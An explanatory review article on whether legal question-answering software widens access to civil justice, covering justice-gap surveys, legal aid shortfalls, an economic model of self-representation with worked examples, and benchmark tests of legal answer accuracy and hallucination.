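# Legal question-answering systems and access to justice: does cheaper legal advice reach people who cannot afford lawyers?

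## Unmet legal need and the systems that answer legal questions

A legal question-answering system is software that answers legal questions asked in ordinary language. It may be a general chatbot or a specialist legal tool. Most of these systems cost the user little or nothing, and many researchers hope they will widen access to justice, meaning the practical ability to understand, use and enforce one's legal rights. This ability requires more than permission to file a case, because a tenant who does not know she has a legal claim cannot benefit from being allowed to bring it.

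The legal problems here are civil, such as evictions, debts, benefit refusals, custody disputes and unpaid wages. An American who faces a criminal charge has a constitutional right to a lawyer, but the Legal Services Corporation noted in *$2 billion needed to address low-income Americans’ unmet civil legal needs* (2026) that no such right exists in civil court. The Corporation, a nonprofit that Congress created in 1974, is the country's largest funder of legal aid, which is free or subsidised legal help for people with low incomes. People who can neither pay a lawyer nor get legal aid handle their legal problems alone. Most of the research on whether software helps them is American or British, and nearly all the figures below are American.

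### The size of the justice gap

The justice gap is the difference between the civil legal problems people have and the help they get with them. To measure it, the Legal Services Corporation had the research organisation NORC survey more than 5,000 adults in late 2021, including 2,003 from households at or below 125% of the federal poverty level. Respondents marked which of 81 listed problems had come up in the past year. The Corporation's report, *The Justice Gap* (2022), estimated that 74% of low-income households had at least one such problem and that 20% had ten or more.

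Its best-known figure is that low-income Americans got no legal help, or too little, for 92% of the problems that affected them substantially. The formula is simple:

justice gap = (problems with no legal help + problems with too little legal help) ÷ all problems

The Corporation counts a problem as having had no legal help if the person did not look for any. Respondents looked for help with only 25% of their substantial problems, so the other 75% all count toward the gap. They got less help than they needed for 66% of the problems they did seek help with, which adds another 16 or 17 percentage points. Problems for which nobody sought legal help therefore make up roughly four-fifths of the gap.

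The 92% may therefore include some problems that needed no lawyer, and it depends on each respondent's own judgment of how much help was enough. Of those who left a problem without legal help, 46% gave cost as a reason. But respondents either thought that a lawyer could not help or were unsure for 74% of their problems. The gap also does not close as income rises, since the same measure for substantial problems was 78% among people with at least four times the poverty-level income.

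In April 2026 the Corporation still cited 92% as the result of its latest survey. The figure dates from about a year before ChatGPT's release, so it provides a baseline but cannot show whether chatbots have changed anything since.

The World Justice Project, a research organisation that surveys people about their legal problems, estimates that 1.4 billion people worldwide have unmet civil justice needs. This estimate cannot be compared directly with the American figure, which is a count of problems rather than people.

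Court files cover only the disputes that reach a court, and most do not. Engstrom and Engstrom (2024) cite a review of national surveys by Rebecca Sandefur, who found that the majority of Americans with civil justice problems take no formal legal action. The usual national figure for how many court cases involve someone without a lawyer comes from the National Center for State Courts' *The Landscape of Civil Litigation in State Courts* (2015), which covers 925,344 cases that closed between July 2012 and June 2013 in ten urban counties. In 76% of them, at least one side, usually the defendant, was a self-represented litigant, meaning a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer ("pro se" in American sources). The sample left out family cases, for which Engstrom and Engstrom cite a share of 72%. The 2015 study is still in use. Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026)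 cites it as one of two sources for putting the share at about three-quarters of twenty million state cases a year.

Newer counts exist for single states. The Colorado Judicial Branch's *Cases and Parties without Attorney Representation in Civil Cases* (2026) covers cases from July 2025 to June 2026, excluding those in Denver County Court. In the county civil courts, which mainly handle debt collection but also hear evictions, 96% of responding parties had no lawyer, compared with 17% of filing parties. A few of those respondents may have hired a lawyer after the count. In family cases, 76% of filing parties and 74% of responding parties had no lawyer. The term "self-represented" therefore includes both debtors whose opponents have lawyers and divorcing couples in which neither spouse has one.

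Many of the debtors never put up a defence. In the ten urban counties, 46% of cases ended in a judgment, and the National Center for State Courts thought most of these were default judgments, which courts typically enter when the defendant does not respond. Three-quarters of all judgments were for less than $5,200. For a defendant in that position, the most valuable legal answer may be the deadline for replying and where to send the reply.

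### Whom legal aid turns away

In 2026, a family of four qualifies for legal aid from organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation if it earns no more than $41,250 a year. The limit for a single person is $19,950. Many people who earn more than this still cannot easily afford a lawyer. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the Struggle to Afford Lawyers Affects Middle-Income Americans* (2026), the 52% of American adults who count as middle class would almost certainly not get a free lawyer.

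For four weeks in October 2021, organisations funded by the Legal Services Corporation logged every request from people who qualified for help. The requests covered about 147,000 problems, and the organisations gave no help with 49% of them. According to the Corporation's *Reports from the Field*, just over half of the rejected problems (52%) fell outside the priorities that each organisation sets to ration its staff. Another 18% fell within the priorities, but the money had run out. In the remaining 30%, the organisation had hoped to help but lost touch with the person or met some similar difficulty. The Corporation attributes this last group to scarcity too, since better-funded offices could do more to follow people up. That is plausible, and it also means that a good part of the shortfall arises from missed calls and paperwork after people have reached the right organisation.

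The organisations expected to give enough help to resolve only 56% of the problems they accepted. Counting the requests they turned down, 71% of all eligible requests would receive no help or too little.

In a more recent count, Jarvis (2026), writing for New Hampshire's bar association, reports that the state's three main civil legal aid organisations received more than 33,000 requests between 2022 and 2024. Thousands of people went unserved, according to Jarvis, because of limited staffing, programme rules and obstacles at intake. Nationally, the Legal Services Corporation has $540 million for 2026 and asked Congress for $2.14 billion for 2027, which it says would let its grantees serve the eligible people they now turn away. In the same month, the White House proposed ending the grants.

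The problems people have most often differ from the ones legal aid mostly handles. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from the Legal Services Corporation's 2021 survey of low-income Americans, and the last column comes from the corporation's four-week count of requests.

| Type of problem | Households with such a problem in a year | People affected who called the impact substantial | Problems for which people sought legal help | Share of the problems legal aid served |
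|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer matters, including debt | 50% | 42% | 14% | 6% |
| Health care | 39% | 30% | 13% | 2% |
| Benefits and other income support | 34% | 50% | 14% | 8% |
| Housing | 33% | 54% | 22% | 36% |
| Family and safety | 26% | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Employment | 23% | 51% | 20% | 2% |

Legal aid organisations give priority to housing and family problems because these affect people most seriously. Debt is more common, but people seldom take it to a lawyer. This pattern has continued. According to the Legal Services Corporation's *New LSC report shows rise in cases involving domestic violence*, housing made up 35.7% of the more than 771,000 cases that its grantees closed in 2025, though consumer and finance cases had grown by 13.7% in a year. The same kinds of problem appear in more than one survey. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys*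 (2025) lists health, consumer and financial matters, income, housing, employment and family as the common types.

### Legal information and legal advice

Legal information describes the law in general, while legal advice applies it to one person's facts. "A landlord must return a deposit within a fixed period, less the cost of damage" is information. "Your landlord has missed the deadline, so write to him this week and claim the full amount" is advice, which many places allow only licensed lawyers to give.

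Legal aid organisations make the same distinction. They provided general information and self-help material for 28% of the problems they handled in October 2021, advice or brief service for 51%, and extended help for 21%. When low-income Americans talked to a lawyer, they most often wanted advice about their specific situation (59% of cases), followed by representation in court (39%) and help with forms (35%).

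A leaflet counts as legal information rather than legal advice because it gives everyone the same text. That distinction is harder to maintain for software that reads a person's own account of a dispute, because any answer that uses the dates and sums they entered begins to look like advice, even with a disclaimer.

### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of system is the guided questionnaire. Lawyers write out the rules as a tree of questions, such as whether the home is a rental, whether the tenancy has ended, and whether the landlord sent a list of deductions. The user picks answers from menus and gets an explanation or a completed letter. The same choices always lead to the same result, so a lawyer can check every branch before anyone uses it. But a questionnaire covers only the situations its writers foresaw, someone has to revise it when the law changes, and the user must first work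 out which questionnaire fits her problem. Tan and Benyekhlef (2025), in *LegalWebAgent*, add that the burden on users grows as such sites cover more areas of law, and that users must still complete the steps where people most often go wrong, such as submitting a form, on their own.

General chatbots, at the other extreme, accept any question in any words and can respond with follow-up questions. They run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to produce text from an enormous body of writing. Unless a chatbot also searches for sources, its statements about the law come from patterns in its training text, which may be out of date or about another place.

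Tools that use retrieval-augmented generation fall between the two. They first look up legal texts and then write an answer from them, so the user still types freely but can open the answer's source. The categories overlap in practice, because a general chatbot that searches the web before replying also uses retrieval, though from sources that no lawyer chose.

Some newer systems carry out tasks as well as answering questions. Tan and Benyekhlef built one that reads a request, plans how to handle it using public websites, navigates the pages and fills in forms. They tested it with three language models on 15 tasks of the kind a resident of Québec might have, including a tenant's question about a sudden rent increase. The two best models completed 13 tasks each. All three completed an online legal form on a practice site built by the researchers, and all three failed a task that required finding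 a court judgment that matched precise search criteria. The test is small and its models are now old, but it suggests that filling in a form may be easier for software than finding the right law.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a tenant types into a retrieval system that she moved out two months ago and wants back the deposit her landlord has kept. The system has to complete five steps to answer her.

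The system must first establish where the home was, because deposit rules differ between countries and between American states. If she has not said, it should ask. Researchers use the term "abstention" for declining to answer, or asking for missing facts, when no safe answer is possible. If the system assumes the wrong place, the rest of its answer will be based on the wrong law. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, list applying another jurisdiction's law by mistake among the main risks of legal tools for the public. Guessing is a general weakness of language models. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 experiment in which, 41.1% of the time, models filled in missing details without saying so and went on to answer.

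Next the system has to identify the legal issue in her story, here the return of a deposit at the end of a tenancy. It may get this wrong if she leaves out facts that she does not know matter. If she left before the lease ran out, or still owed a month's rent, the real dispute is over what the landlord may deduct. Lou and Shin report that chief judges and clerks of American federal district courts have described this problem in papers from people without lawyers, where important facts are missing or lost in the middle of a long narrative. Lou and Shin also cite a study in which laypeople and lawyers used a mock online court portal to write up claims from the same facts. The laypeople were worse at reporting the legally relevant details, although a few did better than some of the lawyers.

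The software then searches a library of legal texts. In a common design, the builders have split the statutes into short passages and converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and selects the few passages whose numbers are closest to it. The passages closest in meaning may not be the law that applies. A repealed version of the deposit statute, or a rule for commercial leases, may match the question as well as the current statute does. The search may also miss an exception that decides the case because it is in another section and worded differently. The library itself may be out of date or lack a local ordinance.

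The language model then receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to answer from them. Even when the passages contain the right text, the model may omit a condition or fill a gap with information from its training. Models use the middle of a long input less than its beginning or end, according to research that Lou and Shin review. The model may also base its answer on the tenant's mistaken premise, for instance that a landlord can never keep any part of a deposit. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

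Last, the system attaches a citation. The provision it cites may not exist, which the tenant can discover by looking it up. Or the provision may be real but not support the system's claim. This error is harder to catch, because the link opens an official-looking page and she would have to read the statute as a lawyer does to notice it.

Small error rates add up over the five steps. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer would be right only about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). These figures are hypothetical, and the steps in real systems are not independent. For example, a system that guesses the wrong place will almost certainly choose the wrong statute.

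### Four separate questions

If all five steps go well, the tenant has a correct answer but still doesn't have her money, and she may have to pay court fees and take a day off work to get it. Whether such a system helps people who cannot afford lawyers depends on four things, which need different kinds of evidence.

The answers must correctly state the law for the relevant place and date, including the exceptions that matter. Researchers test this by asking a system questions with known answers and marking its responses. Lou and Shin object that the questions in the leading legal tests come from experts who have already sorted the facts and removed irrelevant details, so the scores measure the best a model can do rather than how it handles a tenant's own account.

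People have to use the answers well. The tenant must supply the facts, understand the reply, notice any mistakes, and send the letter. A test without users cannot measure any of this, so a system that scores very well may still leave its users no better at deciding what to do.

To help tenants, a legal question-answering system has to improve how their cases end. A landlord may ignore even a perfect letter, or a judge may believe the landlord's account of the damage. Measuring the system's effect requires comparing tenants who had it with similar tenants who did not, ideally in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets it.

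The people who gain must also be those who could not have paid for a lawyer. Landlords and debt collectors can use the same software, and in Colorado's county civil courts about five in six of the parties who bring a case have a lawyer to help them use it. Lou and Shin think the gap between the two sides could grow, because a lawyer can give a model well-organized facts and check its answers. A rising number of users is little evidence that poorer people benefit unless someone also records who the users are. Court files seldom give a party's income, so researchers often use fee waivers, which let people with low incomes file without paying the court fee, as a rough sign of poverty.

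## Why cheaper advice might, or might not, reach people who cannot pay

The hope that software will widen access to justice rests mainly on an argument about price, which runs as follows:

1. The price of lawyers keeps people from getting legal advice.
2. Software brings that price down, often to nothing.
3. More people therefore get advice.
4. People who get advice go on to enforce their rights.

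Researchers who write about legal software often start from the premise that cost keeps people from getting legal advice. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) says that because advice is expensive, "only the wealthy have effective access to justice". *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (2024) calls language models "promising in providing legal advice to laypeople", but warns about hallucination. *JusticeBot* (2023) describes a method for building guided legal tools for the public, and expresses the hope that people who understand the law better will get more of their problems resolved.

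In *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, Bibas (2025), a federal appeals judge, writes that American lawyers serve disputes worth $50,000 or more quite well because they can take their fee out of the winnings, but that poor and even middle-class people often cannot pay $200 an hour for a divorce or an eviction defence. Yet a lawyer who charges $200 an hour may struggle to cover rent, staff, research subscriptions and student loans, so the price cannot fall far while lawyers tailor every job by hand. Bibas does not expect free lawyers to fill the gap, because the Supreme Court refused in 2011 to require one even for a father facing civil contempt over unpaid child support, and lawyers volunteer far too little to meet the need. The remaining options are cheaper helpers, simpler procedure and software. Bibas thinks AI is probably already better than people who represent themselves, and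 predicts that "plunging costs will democratize legal assistance".

An earlier version of the argument comes from Richard Susskind, who wrote in a 2008 book that "many lawyers exaggerate the extent to which their performance depends on deep expertise" (quoted in Simshaw, 2022, *Access to A.I. Justice*). If Susskind is right, software can take over much of lawyers' work. Bibas also draws on a 2010 article by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who found that poor Americans "lump" their problems, meaning they do nothing about them. In most other countries, Bibas adds, helpers without a law licence deal with many of those problems. *Rebooting Justice* (Bibas and Barton, 2017) had earlier paired technology with court reform and asked for "a cheaper, simpler, faster justice system", so even these optimists do not expect software to do the job alone.

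### Shah and Levy's model

Two economists have put the choice a would-be claimant faces into symbols. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, adapt a 1965 model by Gary Becker in which households can either buy a service or produce it themselves. A person with a possible claim has three options, and each has a value:

- not filing: 0
- filing with a lawyer: Y_R − p
- filing alone: Y_P(e) − c(e)

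Y_R is the payoff the person can expect with a lawyer and p is the lawyer's price. Y_P(e) is the payoff she can expect alone if she puts in effort e, and c(e) is what that effort costs her. More effort improves her prospects, but by less and less, while each further hour costs her more than the last. She picks the amount of effort that leaves her best off. She files if either way of filing is worth at least zero, and she hires a lawyer if the price is no higher than

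V = (Y_R − Y_P) + c,

which is the better result a lawyer would get her plus the effort she would be spared.

Shah and Levy treat AI as a tool that makes it easier for people to do their own legal work and increases what they get from a given effort. Filing alone therefore becomes more attractive, and V falls by some amount, a. Lawyers can use the same tools, but Shah and Levy expect them to gain less because they already write adequate documents without AI.

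When V falls, self-represented cases can increase for two reasons. "Entrants" are people who previously would not have found filing worthwhile, with or without a lawyer, and who now file alone. "Switchers" are people who would have hired a lawyer and now represent themselves. Only entrants bring claims they would otherwise have dropped. Shah and Levy estimate the change in the self-represented share as roughly a × f(p), where f(p) measures how many people value a lawyer at close to the going price. This formula holds the pool of filers fixed, so strictly it describes only switchers. Entrants are covered by the condition that people file only if filing is worth at least zero to them.

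Court records seldom show whether people who represent themselves would otherwise have hired a lawyer or not filed at all. In the federal courts, represented filings did not fall as self-represented ones rose, which suggests that the additional self-represented litigants would not otherwise have filed. But Shah and Levy acknowledge that some people may have left their lawyers and been replaced by new clients. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises Shah and Levy for offering both explanations without testing either.

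### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A landlord has kept a tenant's $1,200 deposit, and filing a claim costs $75. If the tenant wins, she gets the whole deposit back but not her expenses.

| Choice | Chance of winning | Expected recovery | Court fee | Lawyer's fee | Own time and effort | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | none | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
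| Hire a lawyer | 80% | $960 | $75 | $900 | $100 | −$115 |
| File alone | 35% | $420 | $75 | $0 | $400 | −$55 |
| File with good free advice | 60% | $720 | $75 | $0 | $200 | $445 |
| File with bad free advice | 20% | $240 | $75 | $0 | $200 | −$35 |

Without software, the tenant does not file, because filing loses money on average with or without a lawyer. A lawyer is worth $840 to her ($540 in better prospects and $300 in saved effort), which is less than the $900 fee. Good free advice makes filing worth $445 and reduces the value of a lawyer to $340. This makes her an entrant, the kind of case the optimists have in mind.

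Suppose the deposit is $3,000 and everything else stays the same. Hiring a lawyer is worth $1,325 and filing alone $575, so this tenant hires the lawyer. Good free advice raises the value of filing alone to $1,525, so she drops the lawyer and comes out $200 ahead on average, even though her chance of winning falls from 80% to 60%. She is a switcher, who already had access to justice and gains only a saving from the free advice.

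But the model leaves out household budgets. A tenant with a $3,000 claim may not have $900 for a lawyer, even if hiring one would be a good investment. She would have filed alone, and good advice raises the value of doing so from $575 to $1,525. Her gain of $950 is nearly five times that of the tenant who could pay. By this calculation, good free advice helps people without savings most, provided they use it.

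Bad advice makes the tenant miscalculate because she cannot recognise it. She files because she expects to gain $445, when her true expected result is a loss of $35.

### People who do not see a legal problem

People often go without legal advice for reasons other than cost. Sandefur (2014), in *Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, surveyed 668 randomly chosen adults in one Midwestern city about events such as unpaid debts, evictions, disputed bills and divorces. The questions did not call these events legal. Residents called only 9% of their problems legal, and attributed 56% to bad luck, life in general or God's plan. When asked why they had not gone to anyone beyond family and friends, they said they saw no need in 46% of cases and thought it would make no difference in 24%. Cost was a factor in 17%.

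In the Legal Services Corporation's later survey, 46% of those who went without legal help cited cost, a much higher share than in Sandefur's survey. The Corporation asked low-income people about legal help, while Sandefur asked people of all incomes about any outside adviser, including social workers and city agencies that charge nothing. Cost probably matters more to poorer people, and more when the help is a lawyer. Sandefur also points out in *The Civil Justice Gap* that many of those who do look for help then find they cannot afford it.

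Sandefur's respondents used a lawyer, or considered using one, for 39% of the problems they saw as legal and 14% of the rest. Some of that difference may arise because people call only serious problems legal. Avoiding advice is also not always a mistake, and Sandefur allows in Law360's *Stripping The False Premises From Civil Justice Problems* that people who expect nothing from outside help are sometimes right.

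Software might reduce this obstacle a little. A tenant who asks a chatbot how to word a message to her landlord may learn from the reply that she has a claim. Shah and Levy list this as a possible effect of AI, alongside cheaper drafting. *QBR* (2025) describes a system for people who do not know which legal principles apply to them. The system generates sample questions and answers from a library of legal education articles, then matches the user's question to them.

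These systems can help only people who ask them something, and Milan Markovic, a law professor, doubts that many will. In Texas A&M's *Without reforms, AI could deepen America’s justice gap, expert says* (2026), Markovic says that not knowing one has a legal problem is probably the most fundamental barrier, and he thinks online AI is unlikely to remove it. Someone who puts a lost deposit down to bad luck, for example, wouldn't think to ask a legal question. The gains would then go mostly to people who already have the time and awareness to look into a claim. This is a prediction from his experience with clients rather than a measurement, but it fits Sandefur's figures.

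### The costs that free advice leaves in place

*JusticeBot* cites the legal scholar Noel Semple, who divides the costs of seeking civil justice in Canada into money, time and psychological strain. Free advice removes the adviser's fee and saves some time, but it does not cover court fees. Filing a claim in US federal court costs $405, which Shah and Levy put at about double the median fee in state courts.

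In the deposit example, a fee waiver would raise the expected value of filing without advice from −$55 to $20, just enough to make filing worthwhile. Even with good advice, the tenant's expected gain of $445 would become a loss of $5 if the case took three more days than she had planned for and she lost $150 in wages on each. She might also win and not be paid. If landlords in her town paid only half of the judgments against them, her expected gain with good advice would fall to $85.

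Disputes are also more likely to harm people with low incomes. People in low-income households told Sandefur that 51% of their problems had led to some harm, such as lost income, fear or damage to health, compared with 30% for people in high-income households.

Advice can sometimes spare people these costs altogether, because a landlord may pay after receiving a letter. Without advice, the tenant would have lost $55 on average by suing, so a landlord who understood her position could safely ignore her. With good advice, she can expect to clear $445 in court, which makes her threat to sue believable. The landlord can expect to lose $720, so any settlement between $445 and $720 leaves both better off. They can settle without anyone taking a day off work or a judge reading the case, so court records would not show the benefit.

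### Room in the courts

Scholars often divide access to justice into legal knowledge, legal expertise and access to a forum that can decide the matter, as *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) notes. Software can supply some knowledge and perhaps some expertise, but a tenant whose landlord ignores her letter still needs access to a judge.

Shah and Levy open with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine that received about five times its usual number of submissions in February 2023, after chatbots had made stories easy to produce. Its editors temporarily closed submissions. Federal courts cannot turn cases away like this, and only Congress can add judges. If software lets many more people file while the number of judges stays the same, each case must wait longer or get less attention, so the software may help each tenant less when a thousand use it. By the end of 2025, Shah and Levy had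 not found federal cases taking longer. Deposit, debt and eviction cases mostly go to state courts, which may be more or less able to adapt than federal courts.

Bibas proposes changing the courts along with the advice. Cases can move fast in small-claims courts, where the rules are simple and some states ban lawyers. Bibas cites a study of one California county whose small-claims court took an average of 57 days from filing to trial and handled about 5,000 cases a year in a single courtroom. Simple rules also leave less for an adviser to explain, so simpler procedure could provide part of the benefit that optimists expect from software.

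### Opponents with the same tools

The price argument also applies to debt collectors, who, like tenants, weigh the likely payoff of a case against the cost of bringing it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a collector holds a debt of $600 and wins 70% of such cases, mostly because the debtor never replies. The expected recovery is $420. If each case costs $450 to prepare and file, suing loses $30 on average, so the collector doesn't sue. If software cuts the cost to $250, suing makes $170 on average. The debtor now faces a lawsuit because legal work has become cheaper, and a company with thousands of similar accounts has to set up the software only once.

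Markovic expects landlords, debt collectors and corporations to bring more cases and press them harder as drafting costs fall, according to Texas A&M. Georgetown Law cites evidence from state courts that corporate filers already use AI, particularly in debt collection, where a few companies bring most of the predatory cases and try to win by default.

Shah and Levy's model fits debtors poorly. A tenant who chooses not to sue gains and loses nothing in the model, but a debtor who ignores a lawsuit will usually lose the full amount claimed. Advice may therefore be worth more to a debtor with a good defence than to a tenant with a good claim. But debtors are also the least likely to ask for advice, since many never respond to the lawsuit.

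When both sides do take part, Shah and Levy fear an "arms race" in which each produces more paper and the courts resolve no more disputes. It is hard to predict who would gain. A self-represented person's documents probably improve more than a lawyer's, which narrows the gap within a single case. But a company that sues in bulk saves on every case it brings, and it may sue more people overall. Markovic proposes that courts demand better proof of facts and law in types of case where one side usually has no lawyer. That would restore some of the cost of suing in bulk, but it would also burden a self-represented tenant who brings her own claim.

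### A two-tier system

Simshaw collects several fears about inequality from the legal literature. In one, people with money keep human lawyers while everyone else has to rely on inferior machines. In another, AI becomes better than unaided lawyers, but only large firms can afford it or have the staff to adapt it to their work, so their wealthy clients gain an even greater advantage. In a third, the technology disappoints, and the present division continues between people who can pay for legal services and those who cannot.

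The first two fears rest on opposite assumptions about how good the software is, so better software would only shift the worry from the quality of the poor person's tool to the quality of the opponent's. Slaw's *A Digital Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) raises the second fear about Canada, where lawyers already had far better digital resources than self-represented people and now have better AI as well.

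Simshaw was writing before ChatGPT, when it was natural to expect powerful systems to be expensive. Anyone with an internet connection can now use a general chatbot, which weakens but does not remove the fear that only large firms will have capable AI. Although optimistic, Bibas concedes that top firms buy better software than the free versions most people use, and that poor people may have less computer access and weaker reading skills.

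How much such a gap matters depends on the task. Someone drafting a simple will or trying to understand a benefits letter has no opponent, so a useful tool helps her even if a rich person has a better one. In a contested eviction, a tool can improve a tenant's case and still leave her at a greater disadvantage, because the outcome depends on how her case compares with the landlord's. The two-tier objection is therefore strong for litigation but fairly weak for much of the everyday legal work that never reaches a court. *Interoperable Legal AI for Access to Justice* (Simshaw, 2025) suggests that consistent design across legal tools and procedures could help self-help users, legal services and courts.

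### Compared with no help at all

Optimists reply that critics compare software with a good lawyer, whom the people in question were never going to have. "Some help is better than no help at all", Bibas writes, and people on long waiting lists for legal aid have little chance of getting a lawyer's human touch. The shortage of legal aid gives this reply considerable support. American legal aid organisations turn away about half of the eligible problems they receive. In England and Wales, the number of offices doing civil legal aid work fell substantially after a 2012 law cut funding, and *Credible, Not Always Correct* describes the "advice deserts" that this helped to create, areas with no law centre, advice centre or legal aid practice. A lawyer also need not be the standard. "Justice is about just resolution, not legal services", Sandefur (2019) writes, and people can resolve many problems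 lawfully without a lawyer.

The reply fails for anyone who would otherwise have had better help, such as the tenant with a $3,000 claim who can afford a lawyer. If free advice persuades her not to use one and the advice is bad, her expected result is $325 instead of $1,325. A poorer tenant who would have reached a legal aid office but stopped after asking a chatbot may lose just as much.

The software can also change what other help is available. Simshaw reports a worry that funders will treat technology as a substitute for legal aid and let the human service shrink. Another worry is that intake systems will send some applicants to a lawyer and the rest to self-help. A chatbot might then be better than nothing for each person who uses it, while more people have no other help. Studying only the users can't show whether this has happened, because the loss falls on people who would have had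 a lawyer under the old budget.

Advice can also do harm. Chase and Harden argue in *Through the AI-Looking Glass and What Consumers Find There* that people in the middle of a legal dispute are less likely to stop and evaluate what they read, especially when it looks polished. This risk matters little in the deposit example, where good advice is worth $445 and bad advice costs $35. A tenant who would otherwise do nothing gains on average as long as the advice is good more than about 7% of the time.

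That result depends on her having little to lose. Suppose instead that a tenant who loses must pay $600 towards the landlord's costs. Filing with good advice is then worth $205, and filing with bad advice loses $515. The advice would have to be good about 72% of the time for using it to be better than doing nothing. It would have to be good even more often in a dispute where someone could lose her home by taking a wrong step.

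## Tests of whether the answers are correct

Free legal advice helps a tenant only if it is good often enough. Researchers measure how often it is good by putting questions to real systems and marking the answers. The results depend heavily on who writes the questions and what counts as a pass.

### Questions written by lawyers

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), an early test, Dahl and colleagues asked general language models about American federal court cases. According to Lou and Shin, the models' hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

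Companies that sell research software to lawyers offered retrieval as the remedy for hallucination. Stanford researchers tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they made fewer errors than GPT-4 but still hallucinated (Stanford HAI, *AI on Trial*). *Train, Retrieve, or Both?* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) gives a hallucination rate of 17% to 33% for such commercial tools. The journal version of the Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free* (2025), is more than a year old, so these results do not describe the models people use now.

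Newer models do much better than older ones on tests of legal reasoning. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks models on many tasks, such as spotting a legal issue, recalling a rule or interpreting a clause. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, compared with 64.37% for GPT-3.5 and 62.43% for the largest version of Llama 2. The top fifty models are within five points of each other, so the test hardly separates them any more. Its questions also suit lawyers better than tenants. In one, the model must identify which of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describes notice requirements, and the correct answer is Rule 4, not Rule 5.

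Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) is a harder test, with questions written by practising lawyers. Each model can search case law and the web for up to three hours before it answers. The lawyers also listed the items that a correct answer must contain, about nine on average, and an answer that lacks any of them counts as wrong. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, just ahead of three models tied on 55.29%. Scores have risen fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google previewed in February, scored 20.67%.

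All-or-nothing marking makes the answers look worse than they are. A model that got each of ten required items right 94% of the time, independently, would pass only 54% of the questions (0.94¹⁰). Vals AI reports that models often satisfy most of the items and miss one or two. It defends the strict rule on the grounds that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one because it seems sound. For a tenant, the danger depends on which item is missing, since she can do without a supporting court case but needs to know the deadline. A language model marks the answers, which adds some error.

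Family law was the hardest area. Models passed 15.9% of the family questions on average, and the best model passed 10 of 22 (45.5%). Family and housing problems make up most of the work of American legal aid organisations, but the test's eight areas do not include housing or consumer debt. The overall ranking is therefore weak evidence about the questions that poor people most need answered.

Good results on this test need not cost much. Gemini 4 Carbon took 52 minutes and cost $8.74 per question, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Max scored within half a point of it in about five minutes for $0.59. A model called GLM Legal scored 41.83% for five cents. Many people will get less than five minutes of searching from a free chatbot, so their answers may be worse than these scores suggest.

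The ranking includes no human score, so a score of 56% does not show that lawyers would do better. An earlier comparison by the same company did include lawyers, and both specialist legal tools and general models matched or exceeded their accuracy on legal research, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

### Correct answers with bad support

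Tests on a single area of law can look more closely at what a user would receive. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, wrote 2,000 questions about renting a home in New South Wales, Australia. They used 1,700 to develop their system and kept 300 for the final test, in which two legal experts graded the replies.

The experts recorded whether each reply reached the expected answer, the usual measure of accuracy, and judged whether it was trustworthy. A trustworthy reply had to apply the right law to the right kind of tenancy and cite material that supported what it said. It also had to be the right kind of reply, since some questions required a request for missing facts, a refusal or a referral. A single serious failure, such as an unsupported deadline or an invented citation, disqualified a reply.

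Liang and colleagues ran the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for every row of the table. Each row adds one safeguard to those above it.

| System | Accurate | Trustworthy | Serious failure | Right kind of reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from retrieved texts | 82.3% | 58.7% | 20.7% | 68.3% |
| Checks that the texts apply to this place and tenancy | 83.0% | 65.7% | 15.7% | 68.7% |
| Selects its evidence before writing | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7% | 69.0% |
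| Checks each statement against the evidence | 83.7% | 78.0% | 8.0% | 69.0% |
| Decides whether to answer, ask, decline or refer | 84.0% | 82.3% | 5.7% | 88.7% |

With the safeguards, accuracy rose only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance, but serious failures fell from 62 replies in 300 to 17. Without the safeguards, at least 23 replies in every 100 gave the expected answer but did not meet the standard for trustworthiness. A tenant who read such a reply might learn correctly that she can challenge a rent increase, but then rely on a time limit that is not in the law.

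The full system did worst on questions about disputes and ending tenancies, where 75.9% of its replies were trustworthy. These are the questions where someone may lose their home. Liang and colleagues note that real renters' accounts are often more complicated than the test questions, and that the results may not hold outside New South Wales. But Llama 3.1 8B is small and dates from 2024, so a current model with the same safeguards might well do better.

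### Whether a legal library helps

Asaria and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the narrower task of naming the provision of Ontario's tenancy law that governs a question. A typical question was how much notice a landlord must give before entering a home. They tested the model on its own, with extra training on questions paired with the right provision, with the ability to search the text of the law, and with both. Each version earned full credit for the correct section and subsection, and half credit for the section alone.

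| Version | Score (maximum 1) | Citations to provisions that do not exist |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.00 | 81% |
| Training only | 0.15 | 15% |
| Search only | 0.44 | 0% |
| Training and search | 0.48 | 0% |

Search clearly helped, but the test had only 27 real questions. One question moves the score by almost 0.04, so the last two rows differ by about one question. The zeros are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers told the model to cite only provisions that the search had found. It could still cite a real but irrelevant provision. On 150 artificial questions, which covered less common parts of the law, the best version scored only 0.33.

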